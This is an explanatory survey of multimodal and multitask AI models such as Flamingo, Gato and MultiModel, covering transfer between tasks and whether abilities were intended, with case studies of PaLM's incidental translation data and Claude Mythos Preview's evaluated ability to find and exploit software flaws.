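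Flamingo's training data consisted of 43 million web pages with their pictures in place, about 2.1 billion pictures with captions and 27 million short videos with descriptions. DeepMind used some of the same data for Gato. The researchers collected the web pages because they alternate between text and pictures, as a prompt with several worked examples does. Flamingo was designed to learn from examples in the prompt, but this ability extended beyond the training format. Its scores continued to improve with up to 32 examples, although no training sequence had more than five pictures.

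With 32 examples per task, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 tests. The table compares it with Frozen and PICa, using the largest number of examples reported for each.

| System | Language model | Examples in each prompt | OK-VQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7 billion weights | 4 | 12.6% | 38.2% |
| PICa | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 16 | 48.0% | 56.1% |
| Flamingo | Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 32 | 57.8% | 67.6% |
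| Best specially trained system in early 2022 | varies | none | 54.4% | 80.2% |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the systems answered different portions of VQAv2, and Alayrac and colleagues used both tests while developing Flamingo. Still, PICa, which gave GPT-3 a sentence about the picture, did much better than Frozen, which connected a smaller language model directly to an encoder trained on three million captions. A direct connection can carry more detail than a caption, but only if the encoder and the connecting layers have had enough training.

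Alayrac and colleagues measured what each ingredient contributed by removing or changing it in a small Flamingo with 3 billion weights. The scores below are averages over five tests, as a percentage of the best published results.

| Version of the small Flamingo | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 70.7 |
| Language model trained further on the picture data | 62.7 |
| No pictures with captions | 60.9 |
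| Language model trained from random weights on the picture data | 57.8 |
| No web pages | 53.4 |

Text pretraining added about 13 points to Flamingo's score, and the web pages added about 17. Frozen, by contrast, scored zero without a text-trained model. Flamingo's picture data also contained a lot of text, so a network trained from scratch could learn much of the language it needed from that. Without text pretraining, Flamingo's score on OK-VQA, a question-answering test, fell by a quarter, from 42.1 to 31.5 percent, while its score for captioning photographs fell by about 14 percent.

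Further training of the language model made the results worse for both Frozen and Flamingo, whereas Rothermel and colleagues got their best results by training the whole model. The difference probably lies in the tasks. It didn't matter if GPT-2 lost its English, because it only had to sort pictures into ten categories and had 40,000 labelled pictures to learn from. Frozen and Flamingo had to answer questions on tasks they had not been trained for, which required what their language models had learned from text. Alayrac and colleagues attribute Flamingo's worse results to the forgetting of this knowledge.

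Keeping a language model intact also preserves its faults. Alayrac and colleagues report that Flamingo sometimes made things up or gave answers that the picture didn't support, and they suspect that patterns the language model learned from text play a part. GPT-3 had done the same with the colour of the snowboarder's jacket, but unlike Flamingo, it couldn't see the picture. Flamingo was also worse at image classification than models like CLIP.

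## Gato and the earlier networks built for many tasks

Frozen and Flamingo added image input to networks already trained on language. Other researchers trained one network on many kinds of task together. The best-known result is Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, two weeks after Flamingo. The developers of these networks chose the tasks in advance and supplied training data for each, so performing those tasks is a designed ability. Transfer, in which training on one task helps or harms performance on another, is much harder to plan.

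### MultiModel, one network for eight tasks

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) presented MultiModel, a network that learned eight tasks at once, five years before Gato. It recognised speech, classified ImageNet pictures, wrote captions and produced parse trees, which show the grammatical structure of a sentence. The other four tasks were translating English to and from German and French. All seven researchers also worked on the transformer, which they published the same month.

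MultiModel has four small converter networks, one for each kind of data. Three of them turn text, pictures and sound into lists of numbers in a common format. A much larger body, which all eight tasks share, does most of the computing. The fourth converter turns the body's output into a category, such as an ImageNet label.

The body combines components from several kinds of specialised network. Convolutions, which are common in image recognition, detect local patterns. Attention, the core of the transformer, relates distant parts of the input. The body also contains 240 small networks called experts but uses only four for each piece of input, so it can have many weights without needing much more computation. The output always starts with a command token, such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree", that identifies the task, because an English sentence might need a translation or a parse tree.

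MultiModel did worse than the specialised systems of its day. The right label was among its top five guesses for 86 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 95 percent for the best network. On BLEU, which scores a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a person's, it got 21.2 for English to German and 30.5 for English to French, while the best systems got 26.0 and 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time tuning the network and expected the gap to shrink.

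They also trained the same design on single tasks to measure transfer. The table shows the share of output tokens each network got right.

| Task | Trained on this task alone | Trained on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 67% | 66% |
| Translating English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Recognising speech | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Joint training made little difference to tasks with a lot of data, but it helped those with less. The gain in parsing looks small in the table because the table reports accuracy per token, and one wrong token makes the whole tree wrong. The share of completely correct trees rose from 11.7 to 14.5 percent. This gain makes sense because the translation data contains a lot of English.

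Kaiser and colleagues then trained a network on parsing and ImageNet only, and it got 12.7 percent of the trees right. Training on photographs is not an obvious way to improve parsing, so if the effect is real, it is a good example of unplanned transfer. The researchers suggest that the two tasks share some basic computations. But they give no margin of error, and a gain of one point could be chance. The network for all eight tasks also had 240 experts, while the single-task networks had 60, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

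### Other shared networks before Gato

Later systems also gained on some tasks and lost on others. Pramanik, Agrawal and Hussain (2019), in *OmniNet*, trained one network to label parts of speech, caption pictures, answer questions about them and recognise activities in videos. This training helped it learn a new task, captioning videos. But it did much worse than separate networks on most of its training tasks, according to *Few-shot Multimodal Multitask Multilingual Learning* (2023). Hu and Singh (2021), in *UniT*, shared 201 million weights among seven tasks, an eighth of what separate networks would have needed. Joint training raised the score for judging whether a picture supports a sentence from 70.5 to 73.2 percent, but lowered the score for a similar task with two sentences from 84.2 to 80.9. Tasks that combine pictures and text could benefit from practice with each, while tasks with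 one modality got less training time and benefited little from the other tasks. Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver IO*, showed that one design could handle language, motion in video and the game StarCraft II, but they did not train a single set of weights to do all three.

### How Gato turns its tasks into tokens

Gato's training data covers 604 tasks. Of these, 596 are control tasks, in which the network has to act, for example by playing a video game or moving a robot arm. The other eight are datasets of text, or of pictures with text, such as captions and questions about photographs.

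Gato has fewer special parts than MultiModel. A single transformer with 1.2 billion weights does nearly all of the work.

Gato's text tokens come from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0. A small image network converts each square of pixels in a picture into a vector of the length the transformer uses. These squares have no token numbers, unlike DALL·E's image codes.

Button presses are already whole numbers, and Gato uses 0 to 1,023 for them. A button and a piece of a word can have the same number, so the network has to tell them apart from context.

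Continuous quantities, such as the speed or torque of a joint, take two steps. If a quantity can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, the program first compresses it with this formula:

$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100\,|x|+1)}{\ln(100\cdot 256+1)}$$

Here sgn(*x*) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The program then finds which of the 1,024 bins the result falls in and adds 32,000 to the bin's number to place it after the text tokens. The formula keeps more detail for small values than for large ones. Speeds of 3 and 4 end up 15 bins apart, while speeds of 100 and 101 end up in neighbouring bins. A torque of 0.25 is already within the range, so it skips the formula, goes into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640.

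In a control task, the sequence represents each moment in turn as the agent's observations, a separator, and then its actions. For a robot arm, the observations might be square patches of a camera image and the positions of the joints, and the actions might be one token for each motor command.

### Learning by imitation

Gato learned its games by imitating recorded play rather than by trial and error. For most control tasks, DeepMind had trained a separate expert agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers recorded what these experts observed and did, and trained Gato to predict their next action. In some environments, they kept only the recordings in which the expert earned at least 80 percent of its usual score.

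Gato uses the next-token loss introduced earlier but counts only text and the experts' actions. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to a robot's next three motor commands. These add 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 to the loss, or 2.30 in total, and the camera picture adds nothing.

Many tasks look alike at the start. The first image may not show, for example, whether a simulated arm has to open a drawer or press a button. Reed and colleagues therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another recording of the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of a recording, where the result is visible. After training, a user can choose a task by starting the sequence with a short demonstration of it.

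The program then adds the first observation, and Gato generates an action one token at a time. The game or robot carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

Gato is slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2 and less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. DeepMind limited its size so that the model could control a real robot without delays. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that training Gato cost about $49,000, based on DeepMind's use of 256 specialised chips for four days and a public rental price of two dollars per chip-hour. The commenter put the cost of PaLM, a language model Google had published a month earlier, at more than $11 million.

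### How well Gato did

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and placed its average score on a scale where 0 percent is the score of an agent acting at random and 100 percent is the expert's. If a random agent gets 10 points in a game, the expert 110 and Gato 70, Gato's score is 60 percent. Gato scored above 50 percent on more than 450 of the 596 control tasks, or about three quarters. The paper gives the total as 604, but that includes eight datasets that have no expert to compare with.

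Some of the tasks also allow a comparison with specialised systems.

| Test | Gato | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games at average human level or better, out of 51 | 23 | 44 for a network of the same size trained only on Atari |
| Hardest level of BabyAI, a game of following written instructions | 75% | 77% and 90% for two earlier systems |
| Stacking blocks of new shapes with a real robot | 50.2% | 49% |

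The Atari result suggests that training one network on everything made it considerably worse at Atari games. The Atari-only network fell short of the average human on seven games, and the experts it had learned from fell short on those games too. Gato trained on recordings of the same games but reached human level on only about half as many as the Atari-only network did. Gato also had to use the same weights for hundreds of other tasks, and Atari was only a small part of its training. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Reed and colleagues think a larger Gato would do better.

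Separate networks for each game can also require far fewer resources. *Gato's Generalisation*, a forum post, compares Gato with DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that trains a new network for each Atari game. DQN used several times less game experience and far fewer weights.

In the robot test, the arm had to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. Reed and colleagues used five sets of blocks whose shapes were not in the training data and made 200 attempts with each. Gato led a system that only stacked blocks by 1.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance over 1,000 attempts, so the two were about equally good. This is still a respectable result for a network that also plays Atari.

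Gato was much weaker at language. Reed and colleagues describe its captioning and conversation as rudimentary, and its chat answers as often superficial or wrong. In one published conversation, it gave Marseille as the capital of France. About 85 percent of its training went to control tasks, so it trained on far less text than language models of a similar size.

### Whether one task helped with another

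To test transfer, Reed and colleagues left four control tasks out of the training data. They then fine-tuned networks from four starting points on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. The first starting point was a network trained on all of Gato's other data, the second was trained only on tasks from the same collection as the new one, and the third only on text and pictures. The fourth had random weights. To reduce the computing needed, they used a version of Gato with 364 million weights.

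| New task | Best starting point | Effect of training on text and pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | All data, by a small margin | Harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Same collection, with no gain from adding the rest | Benefit |
| Boxing, an Atari game | Random weights | No benefit |

On the pole and assembly tasks, training on data from other collections helped a little, even though those collections involved different bodies and goals. Neither task uses pictures, so training on captions helped little, and on the assembly task the network did worse with it than when starting from random weights. The maze task uses fairly natural-looking pictures, and Reed and colleagues suggest that what the network had learned from captioned photographs carried over to them.

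Boxing is the most surprising failure, because the training data included 50 other Atari games. The researchers suspect that Boxing's pictures look too different from everything else. A commenter on LessWrong suggested a more general reason, which is that each Atari game always looks the same, so a network can rely on shortcuts that work only in that game. It might learn that a white square in one part of the screen means danger, which would be useless in the next game. Photographs vary much more, so a network needs a more general idea of a dog to recognise dogs in them.

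A second test used the real robot. All of the stacking data in Gato's training showed the red block going onto the blue one, so Reed and colleagues tested it on stacking blue on green. They controlled the arm by hand to record 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on these and some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never stayed up.

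Earlier training helped a lot here, but the Atari and caption data probably contributed little. Gato had already seen thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking similar blocks. It had to learn a new goal, while the other network also had to learn how to grip and release. Comparing Gato with a network trained only on the stacking data would have shown how much the other tasks contributed.

In another test on the robot, Gato matched the expert at stacking new shapes after fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations and outperformed the expert after fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000. In simulation, the 79-million-weight version adapted clearly worse than the two larger ones.

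### Why a prompt was not enough

GPT-3 can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, and Reed and colleagues would have liked to teach Gato the same way. But recordings of actions are very long, and Gato can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, because a longer context would have needed more memory than the researchers' chips had. Suppose a game picture is split into 16 squares of one token each. With a separator and a button press, each moment takes 18 tokens, so Gato can take in 56 moments. If it acts 15 times a second, this is less than four seconds of play. A translation example for GPT-3 might contain the whole task in 30 tokens, but four seconds of a game may not include a point being scored.

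The demonstrations at the start of a sequence show Gato which of its known tasks to perform, but they are too short to teach it a new one. Reed and colleagues therefore had to change the weights for every new task, as developers had done with language models before GPT-3.

### The dispute of 2022

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's developers, thought the main problem of artificial intelligence had been solved in principle. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over", he wrote on Twitter, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind*. He thought the remaining work was mostly to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, and to add better memory and more modalities.

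Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, replied in the first issue of his newsletter. He called the approach "Alt Intelligence", because it uses huge amounts of data, much of it from human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, he saw nothing wrong with trying it, since nobody yet knew how to build a system as flexible as a person. He objected to the confidence that scale alone would be enough. He also wrote that he would take his children to a neurologist if they routinely made mistakes like Gato's.

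The mistakes were weak evidence about the effects of scale, because Gato was small and had little training on language. Flamingo, which was nearly 70 times larger, was already much better at describing pictures. But de Freitas's claim also went well beyond the results. Gato's tests covered three sizes, from 79 million to 1.2 billion weights, and performance on tasks from the training data improved steadily with size. The tests could not show whether further growth would help with tasks that had no recorded examples.

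Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also thought scale would not be enough. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* reports his view that the field was still missing some fundamental concepts.

A more technical argument took place on the forum LessWrong. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was struck by how simple the method was. A few years earlier, networks that learned several Atari games at once had done badly, because training on one game damaged performance on others. Researchers had needed careful engineering to get a single network to play 57 games at a mediocre level. DeepMind had now added robots, captions and web text, and had successfully trained one network on everything together. He concluded that learning many tasks at once becomes easy when a network is large enough.

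Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, was less surprised. He pointed out that a network could reserve a tenth of its weights, about 100 million, for each kind of task, which is plenty for Gato's games and robots. Having all the tasks in one network would then be little more than a convenient way to store them. He expected companies to get more value from separate networks that use each other as tools. He later clarified that he would care about a general agent if it beat specialised ones at their own tasks or could do something new, but his impression was that Gato showed little benefit of this kind.

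Branwen and Shah mostly addressed different questions. The results support Branwen's point that one network can learn hundreds of unrelated tasks without special engineering, although Gato's Atari scores suggest that sharing one network still hurt performance. They also support Shah's point that learning so many tasks together brought few benefits. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), which reviewed the field that autumn, similarly found that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared design.

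People in the LessWrong discussion also disagreed about whether imitation could lead to general intelligence. One argued that Gato only copies, whereas an agent such as Dreamer, which learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it, can improve beyond its examples. Imitation did limit Gato, since each new skill needed an expert to copy. Others replied that a network that predicts enough actions may also learn some planning. Gato's published tests can't settle this, because nobody looked for plans inside the network.

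### What later agents showed about transfer

Later in May 2022, Google researchers presented the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network trained on 41 Atari games. When they fine-tuned it on games it had not seen, it adapted quickly from small amounts of data, so transfer between Atari games could succeed despite Gato's failure on Boxing.

The clearest evidence from robots came in late 2023, when a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. Laboratories with little data gained the most. On their robots, a network trained on the shared data succeeded about 50 percent more often than the laboratories' own methods. For laboratories with a lot of data, the same network did no better than one trained only on their recordings, but a much larger network did. MultiModel had also improved most on tasks with little data.

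Size also mattered in a 2023 study by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta. Small networks that learned two modalities together did worse than separate networks that learned one each. From many small training runs, the researchers predicted how large a network would have to be to benefit from learning both. They then trained one with 30 billion weights on speech and text, and it did better than separate networks, as predicted. That network was 25 times Gato's size, so Gato may have been too small to benefit much from its mixture of data, although the study did not include robots or games.

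Most developers of general agents have since stopped training them from random weights. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of control tasks, but notes that starting from scratch takes a lot of computing. Researchers now often begin with a large model already trained on text and images. This extends Flamingo's approach by adding actions as an output, and it gives the agent knowledge it could hardly get from recordings of robots.

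*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, an agent that controls robots, plays games and operates apps through their interfaces. Its developers first trained it to imitate recordings, as DeepMind had done with Gato. The resulting agent was capable but rarely recovered from its mistakes, because recordings of successful attempts contain few examples of recovery. The developers therefore added reinforcement learning so that GEA could also learn from its own attempts. In a simulated task of finding and picking up objects in unfamiliar homes, GEA succeeded 83 percent of the time. It beat a specialised agent that could read the exact state of the simulation, even though GEA worked from images.

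GEA shows that a general agent can match or beat specialised ones, but the variety of its tasks was only one of its advantages. It also started from a pretrained model and practised by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Its developers conclude that both the data from different areas and the reinforcement learning were important.

More varied training data can still hurt performance. *OmniActor* (2025) presents an agent that operates both computer screens and robots. When its developers first mixed the two kinds of data, performance got worse. They found that the tasks helped each other in the network's early layers but conflicted in the later ones. This is plausible, since both tasks begin with recognising objects in a picture but end in very different actions, such as a click or an arm movement. The developers therefore shared the early layers between the tasks and gave each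 task its own weights in the later ones. MultiModel, by contrast, had separate networks for its inputs and shared the middle of the network.

By October 2026, broad transfer was still a research goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a general agent should learn reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the effects of actions, and adapt it to each new task. For example, a network that had learned how things fall from a set of blocks could apply that knowledge to cups. Gato was not trained to predict what would happen next in a game or to a robot, because its loss ignored every observation except text.

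## Whether it matters that an ability was intended

DeepMind chose all of Gato's training tasks in advance. GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI never chose programming as a task for it. The table below covers three questions about these and other abilities. In the last column, "expected" means that the developers built the model to have the ability but published no dated prediction.

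| Ability | Did the developers aim at it? | Did the training data contain examples? | Did anyone forecast it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 learning a task from its prompt | Yes, they trained it partly to test this | Unclear | Yes |
| GPT-3 writing code | No | Yes, on ordinary web pages | No known forecast |
| GPT-J writing code | Yes | Yes, about 8% of the text came from GitHub | Yes, in general terms |
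| Codex writing Python | Yes | Yes, 159 GB | Expected |
| Image GPT learning to tell objects apart | Yes | Pictures, but no labels | Expected |
| DALL·E drawing from captions | Yes | Yes | Expected, but not for odd combinations |
| DALL·E redrawing a given picture | No | Probably, in pictures with two panels | No known forecast |
| CLIP sorting pictures by category name | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| CLIP reading words in pictures | No | Yes, such as shop signs | No known forecast |
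| CLIP steering an image generator | No | No | Only that unforeseen uses would appear |
| Frozen answering questions about pictures | Yes | Questions in text, but very few about pictures | Expected |
| Gato playing games and moving robots | Yes | Yes, recordings of every task | Expected |

The developers did not plan four of these twelve abilities. They had usually taught them by accident, because the training data for three of the four contained examples or probably did. The exception is steering an image generator, where CLIP only scored the pictures, as OpenAI had trained it to do.

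The twelve abilities are not a fair sample, because people write about surprises that impress or worry them, and the list can't include abilities that no one has found yet.

### Tests, safeguards and limits

Intention matters partly because developers test for the abilities they intend. OpenAI wrote 164 problems to test Codex's programming. It published no such test with GPT-3, and according to Amodei, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites.

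Developers also prepare for the misuse of abilities they know about, which they can't do for abilities they haven't discovered. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a coding model as the first that OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", which are flaws that an attacker could use. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack by itself, but it released the model with its most extensive protections against hacking up to that point, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the advanced abilities.

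A developer who trains for an ability can decide what to leave out, a choice nobody makes when the ability arises as a by-product. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws in software. The team deliberately left out work that clearly favours attackers, such as writing malicious software.

Someone who doubts that intention matters can answer that tests protect people, and that although developers tend to test for the abilities they intend, they can test for others too. Anthropic, for example, had tracked its models' hacking skills for several years, although it regarded the skills of its earlier models as by-products of building useful assistants.

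This answer works for hacking because people had worried about it long before any model was good at it. It works less well for abilities that nobody anticipated. OpenAI had no reason to test whether DALL·E could turn a photograph of a cat into a sketch. Even a known ability can have consequences that the tests don't cover, as OpenAI found with CLIP's ability to read text.

### What training can't see

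The opposing argument is that developers' wishes can affect a model only through choices such as the data, the loss and the size of the network. Suppose two laboratories train identical networks on the same web pages in the same order, starting from the same random weights. The first wants a chatbot and hasn't noticed that some pages contain French recipes with English translations. The second chose the pages for those recipes. If the computers do the same arithmetic, the two networks end up with identical weights and translate equally well. The programming models fit this argument, because the amount of code in the training text explains most of the difference between GPT-J's scores and Codex's.

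Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to take on new tasks without being trained for each one. Programming was one such task, so one could call it an intended success, just as drawing an accordion-shaped tapir was a success at drawing from captions. Whether an ability counts as intended therefore depends on how broadly someone describes the goal. A goal as broad as "a model that does useful things with text" would cover translating recipes, writing programs and breaking into computers.

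Such a broad goal gives a developer reason to expect surprises but little help in deciding what to test, because it doesn't specify what the surprises might be. The narrower description is more useful for choosing tests, and by that description OpenAI was not trying to teach GPT-3 to program.

The example of the two laboratories also leaves out how much intentions usually change the training. When OpenAI wanted a model that could program, it collected code and changed the network's list of tokens. Some kinds of training hardly ever happen by accident. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires someone to build tasks for the model to attempt and a program that checks whether it succeeded.

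A developer's stated aim is useful evidence about training data that outsiders can't see. If OpenAI says it trained a model to find flaws, the training almost certainly included many examples of flaws. But the lack of such an aim doesn't show that examples were absent, because a developer can supply millions of examples of an ability it didn't aim for, as Google did with translation.

### Translation in PaLM

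PaLM is a language model with 540 billion weights that Google published in April 2022. It could translate between many languages, although Google had not deliberately given it the collections of translated sentences used to train ordinary translation systems. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) investigates whether translations had got into the training text anyway. It calls the unintended mixture of languages "incidental bilingualism".

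PaLM's training text contained 780 billion tokens. Half came from social media conversations, 27 percent from web pages, and the rest from books, code, Wikipedia and news. The researchers divided the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and used a program to label the language of each token. A piece counted as bilingual if it contained long enough runs of both English and one of 44 other languages. About 1.4 percent of the pieces were bilingual.

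When a page has text in two languages, one text isn't necessarily a translation of the other. The researchers read 100 of the English-French pieces and sorted them by hand.

| What the English-French pieces contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text that happened to be on the same page | 24% |
| Names or titles quoted in their original language | 21% |
| Translations | 20% |
| Text with a related meaning, such as a summary | 20% |
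| Conversations that switched between languages | 10% |
| Pieces that the program had labelled wrongly | 5% |

To count the translations, Briakou and colleagues split the bilingual pieces into sentences. They used a network that turns sentences from many languages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. CLIP compares pictures and captions in much the same way. For each sentence in a piece's less common language, the program found the closest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if the two were close enough.

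With this method, the researchers found more than 30 million pairs in 0.34 percent of the pieces. Each of the 44 languages had at least thousands of pairs, and French had about 3.3 million. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers looked only for whole sentences translated to or from English.

The accidental examples were almost as good for training as standard ones. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system from scratch on the French pairs, and it scored 37.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

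These counts show that PaLM's training text included translations, but not that PaLM learned to translate by training on them. To test whether it did, the researchers trained smaller PaLM models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on four versions of a dataset of 51.2 million stretches of text. In the full version, about 0.5 percent of the stretches contained translations. In the second, the researchers replaced those stretches with bilingual text that contained no detected translations. In the third, they replaced all the bilingual text with text in a single foreign language, and in the fourth they used only English. The total amount of text was the same in all four. The table shows how well the models translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

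| Training text | BLEU, 1 billion weights | BLEU, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing 0.5 percent of the text lowered the small model's score by 59 percent and the larger model's by 7.5 percent. With five worked examples in the prompt, the small model lost 5.9 of its 14.8 points and the larger one lost 3.0 of its 30.4.

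The larger model may have lost so little because it learned to connect the languages from separate French and English texts, or because it needed only the few translations that the researchers' tools had missed. The tools certainly missed some foreign text, since the 8-billion-weight model scored 17.3 after training on text that was supposed to be all English. It could do this only with languages in the Latin alphabet, whose words often resemble English ones. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size, so it is unknown how much of PaLM's own ability came from the 30 million pairs.

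Inspecting the data also helped Briakou and colleagues improve PaLM's translations. Translations in the training text often followed a label, and many labels named the language in that language, such as "Français:" instead of "French:". The researchers put such labels into their prompts for the full PaLM. When it translated out of English with no examples, its average score rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a 100-point scale that compares short runs of letters. Most of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language 97 percent of the time instead of 69. With five examples in the prompt, the label made no difference.

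PaLM supports the view that the data matter more than the intention. If Google had counted the translations in the training data beforehand, it would have had strong reason to expect the model to translate. Languages with more ordinary text also had more pieces of text with translations (the correlation was 0.94), so a developer who adds Greek text to help a model read Greek will usually add Greek translations too.

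But the researchers made this count after people had seen PaLM translate. They needed a language labeller, a sentence matcher and several filters, all chosen with translation in mind. Developers can't design such a search for an ability nobody has thought of, so searching the data is more useful for explaining unexpected abilities than for anticipating them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Largely because of this ability, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who were to use the model to make important software safer.

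In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own technical account, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which they argue made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. This is plausible, because repairing a flaw requires understanding what could go wrong if it stayed.

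In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with the later model Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found flaws, one of them 27 years old, that it can't have memorised from its training text because nobody had reported them before.

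Outside testers confirmed the skill. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

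The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had improved much at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose after its release, reaching 262 percent above the 2025 level in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

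### By-product or targeted training

None of these tests shows where the skill came from. A rival explanation, which is not based on inside information, is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on attacking and defending software.

Hacking suits this kind of training. It is hard to break into a program but easy to check whether someone has done so, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the tools to train models on programming tasks, and it could have turned its safety tests for hacking into exercises. Mythos Preview also improved more at hacking than at most other things, whereas more pretraining usually brings smaller gains over a wide range of skills.

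The first three points show only that Anthropic could have trained the model this way. The uneven improvement is better evidence, but success rates can exaggerate the unevenness. On AISI's simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. That gain is substantial, but it looks much larger when only complete attacks count, because Opus 4.6 had never finished one. A general improvement in reliability could produce such a result without any special training.

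The model also improved in general. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic combines hundreds of tests into one index and estimates that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. It calls the uncertainty large and attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers, but keeps the details of those advances secret. This partly supports the by-product explanation, since a model that improves at most things should improve at hacking too.

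In 2025, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and repair flaws. Anthropic wrote that it would keep improving its models' defensive skills and would next make Claude reliable at repairing flaws. If Mythos Preview got such training, Carlini and colleagues' statement could still be true of exploitation, which the 2025 team had avoided. The skill would then be partly designed and partly a by-product, because training in defense would also have improved the model's offensive ability.

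Epoch AI's distinction fits either explanation. The clearest jump was in exploiting flaws. If Anthropic still avoided training for exploitation in 2026, this suggests that the improvement was a by-product. Targeted training could explain it if Anthropic had dropped that rule.

Carlini and colleagues are in a position to know how Anthropic trained the model, and a false statement would damage the company if it came out, so their statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the word "explicitly" leaves room for a good deal of training on closely related tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article about the release, drops that qualifier when it repeats the claim and states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks.

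### What it would take to find out

A test measures what a finished model can do. Suppose one company trains a model only on general programming and another adds a thousand hacking exercises. If both models complete AISI's attack in 3 of 10 attempts, an evaluator can't tell from the scores which company added the exercises.

Outsiders would need to know what was in the training to tell the two apart. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the data only as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and it doesn't list the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to explain Codex's skill in languages other than Python.

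A list of the training tasks would answer much of the question. Training a second model without the security tasks and comparing the two would be better still, as Briakou and colleagues did with translations. They could do this because they had access to PaLM's training text, and even they could do it only for much smaller models.

Even a complete record of the training data would leave some doubt about intention. A collection of programming exercises might include a thousand security flaws because the developers wanted the model to learn hacking, or because they gathered every repair task available. Finding out which would require reading what they wrote at the time or asking them.

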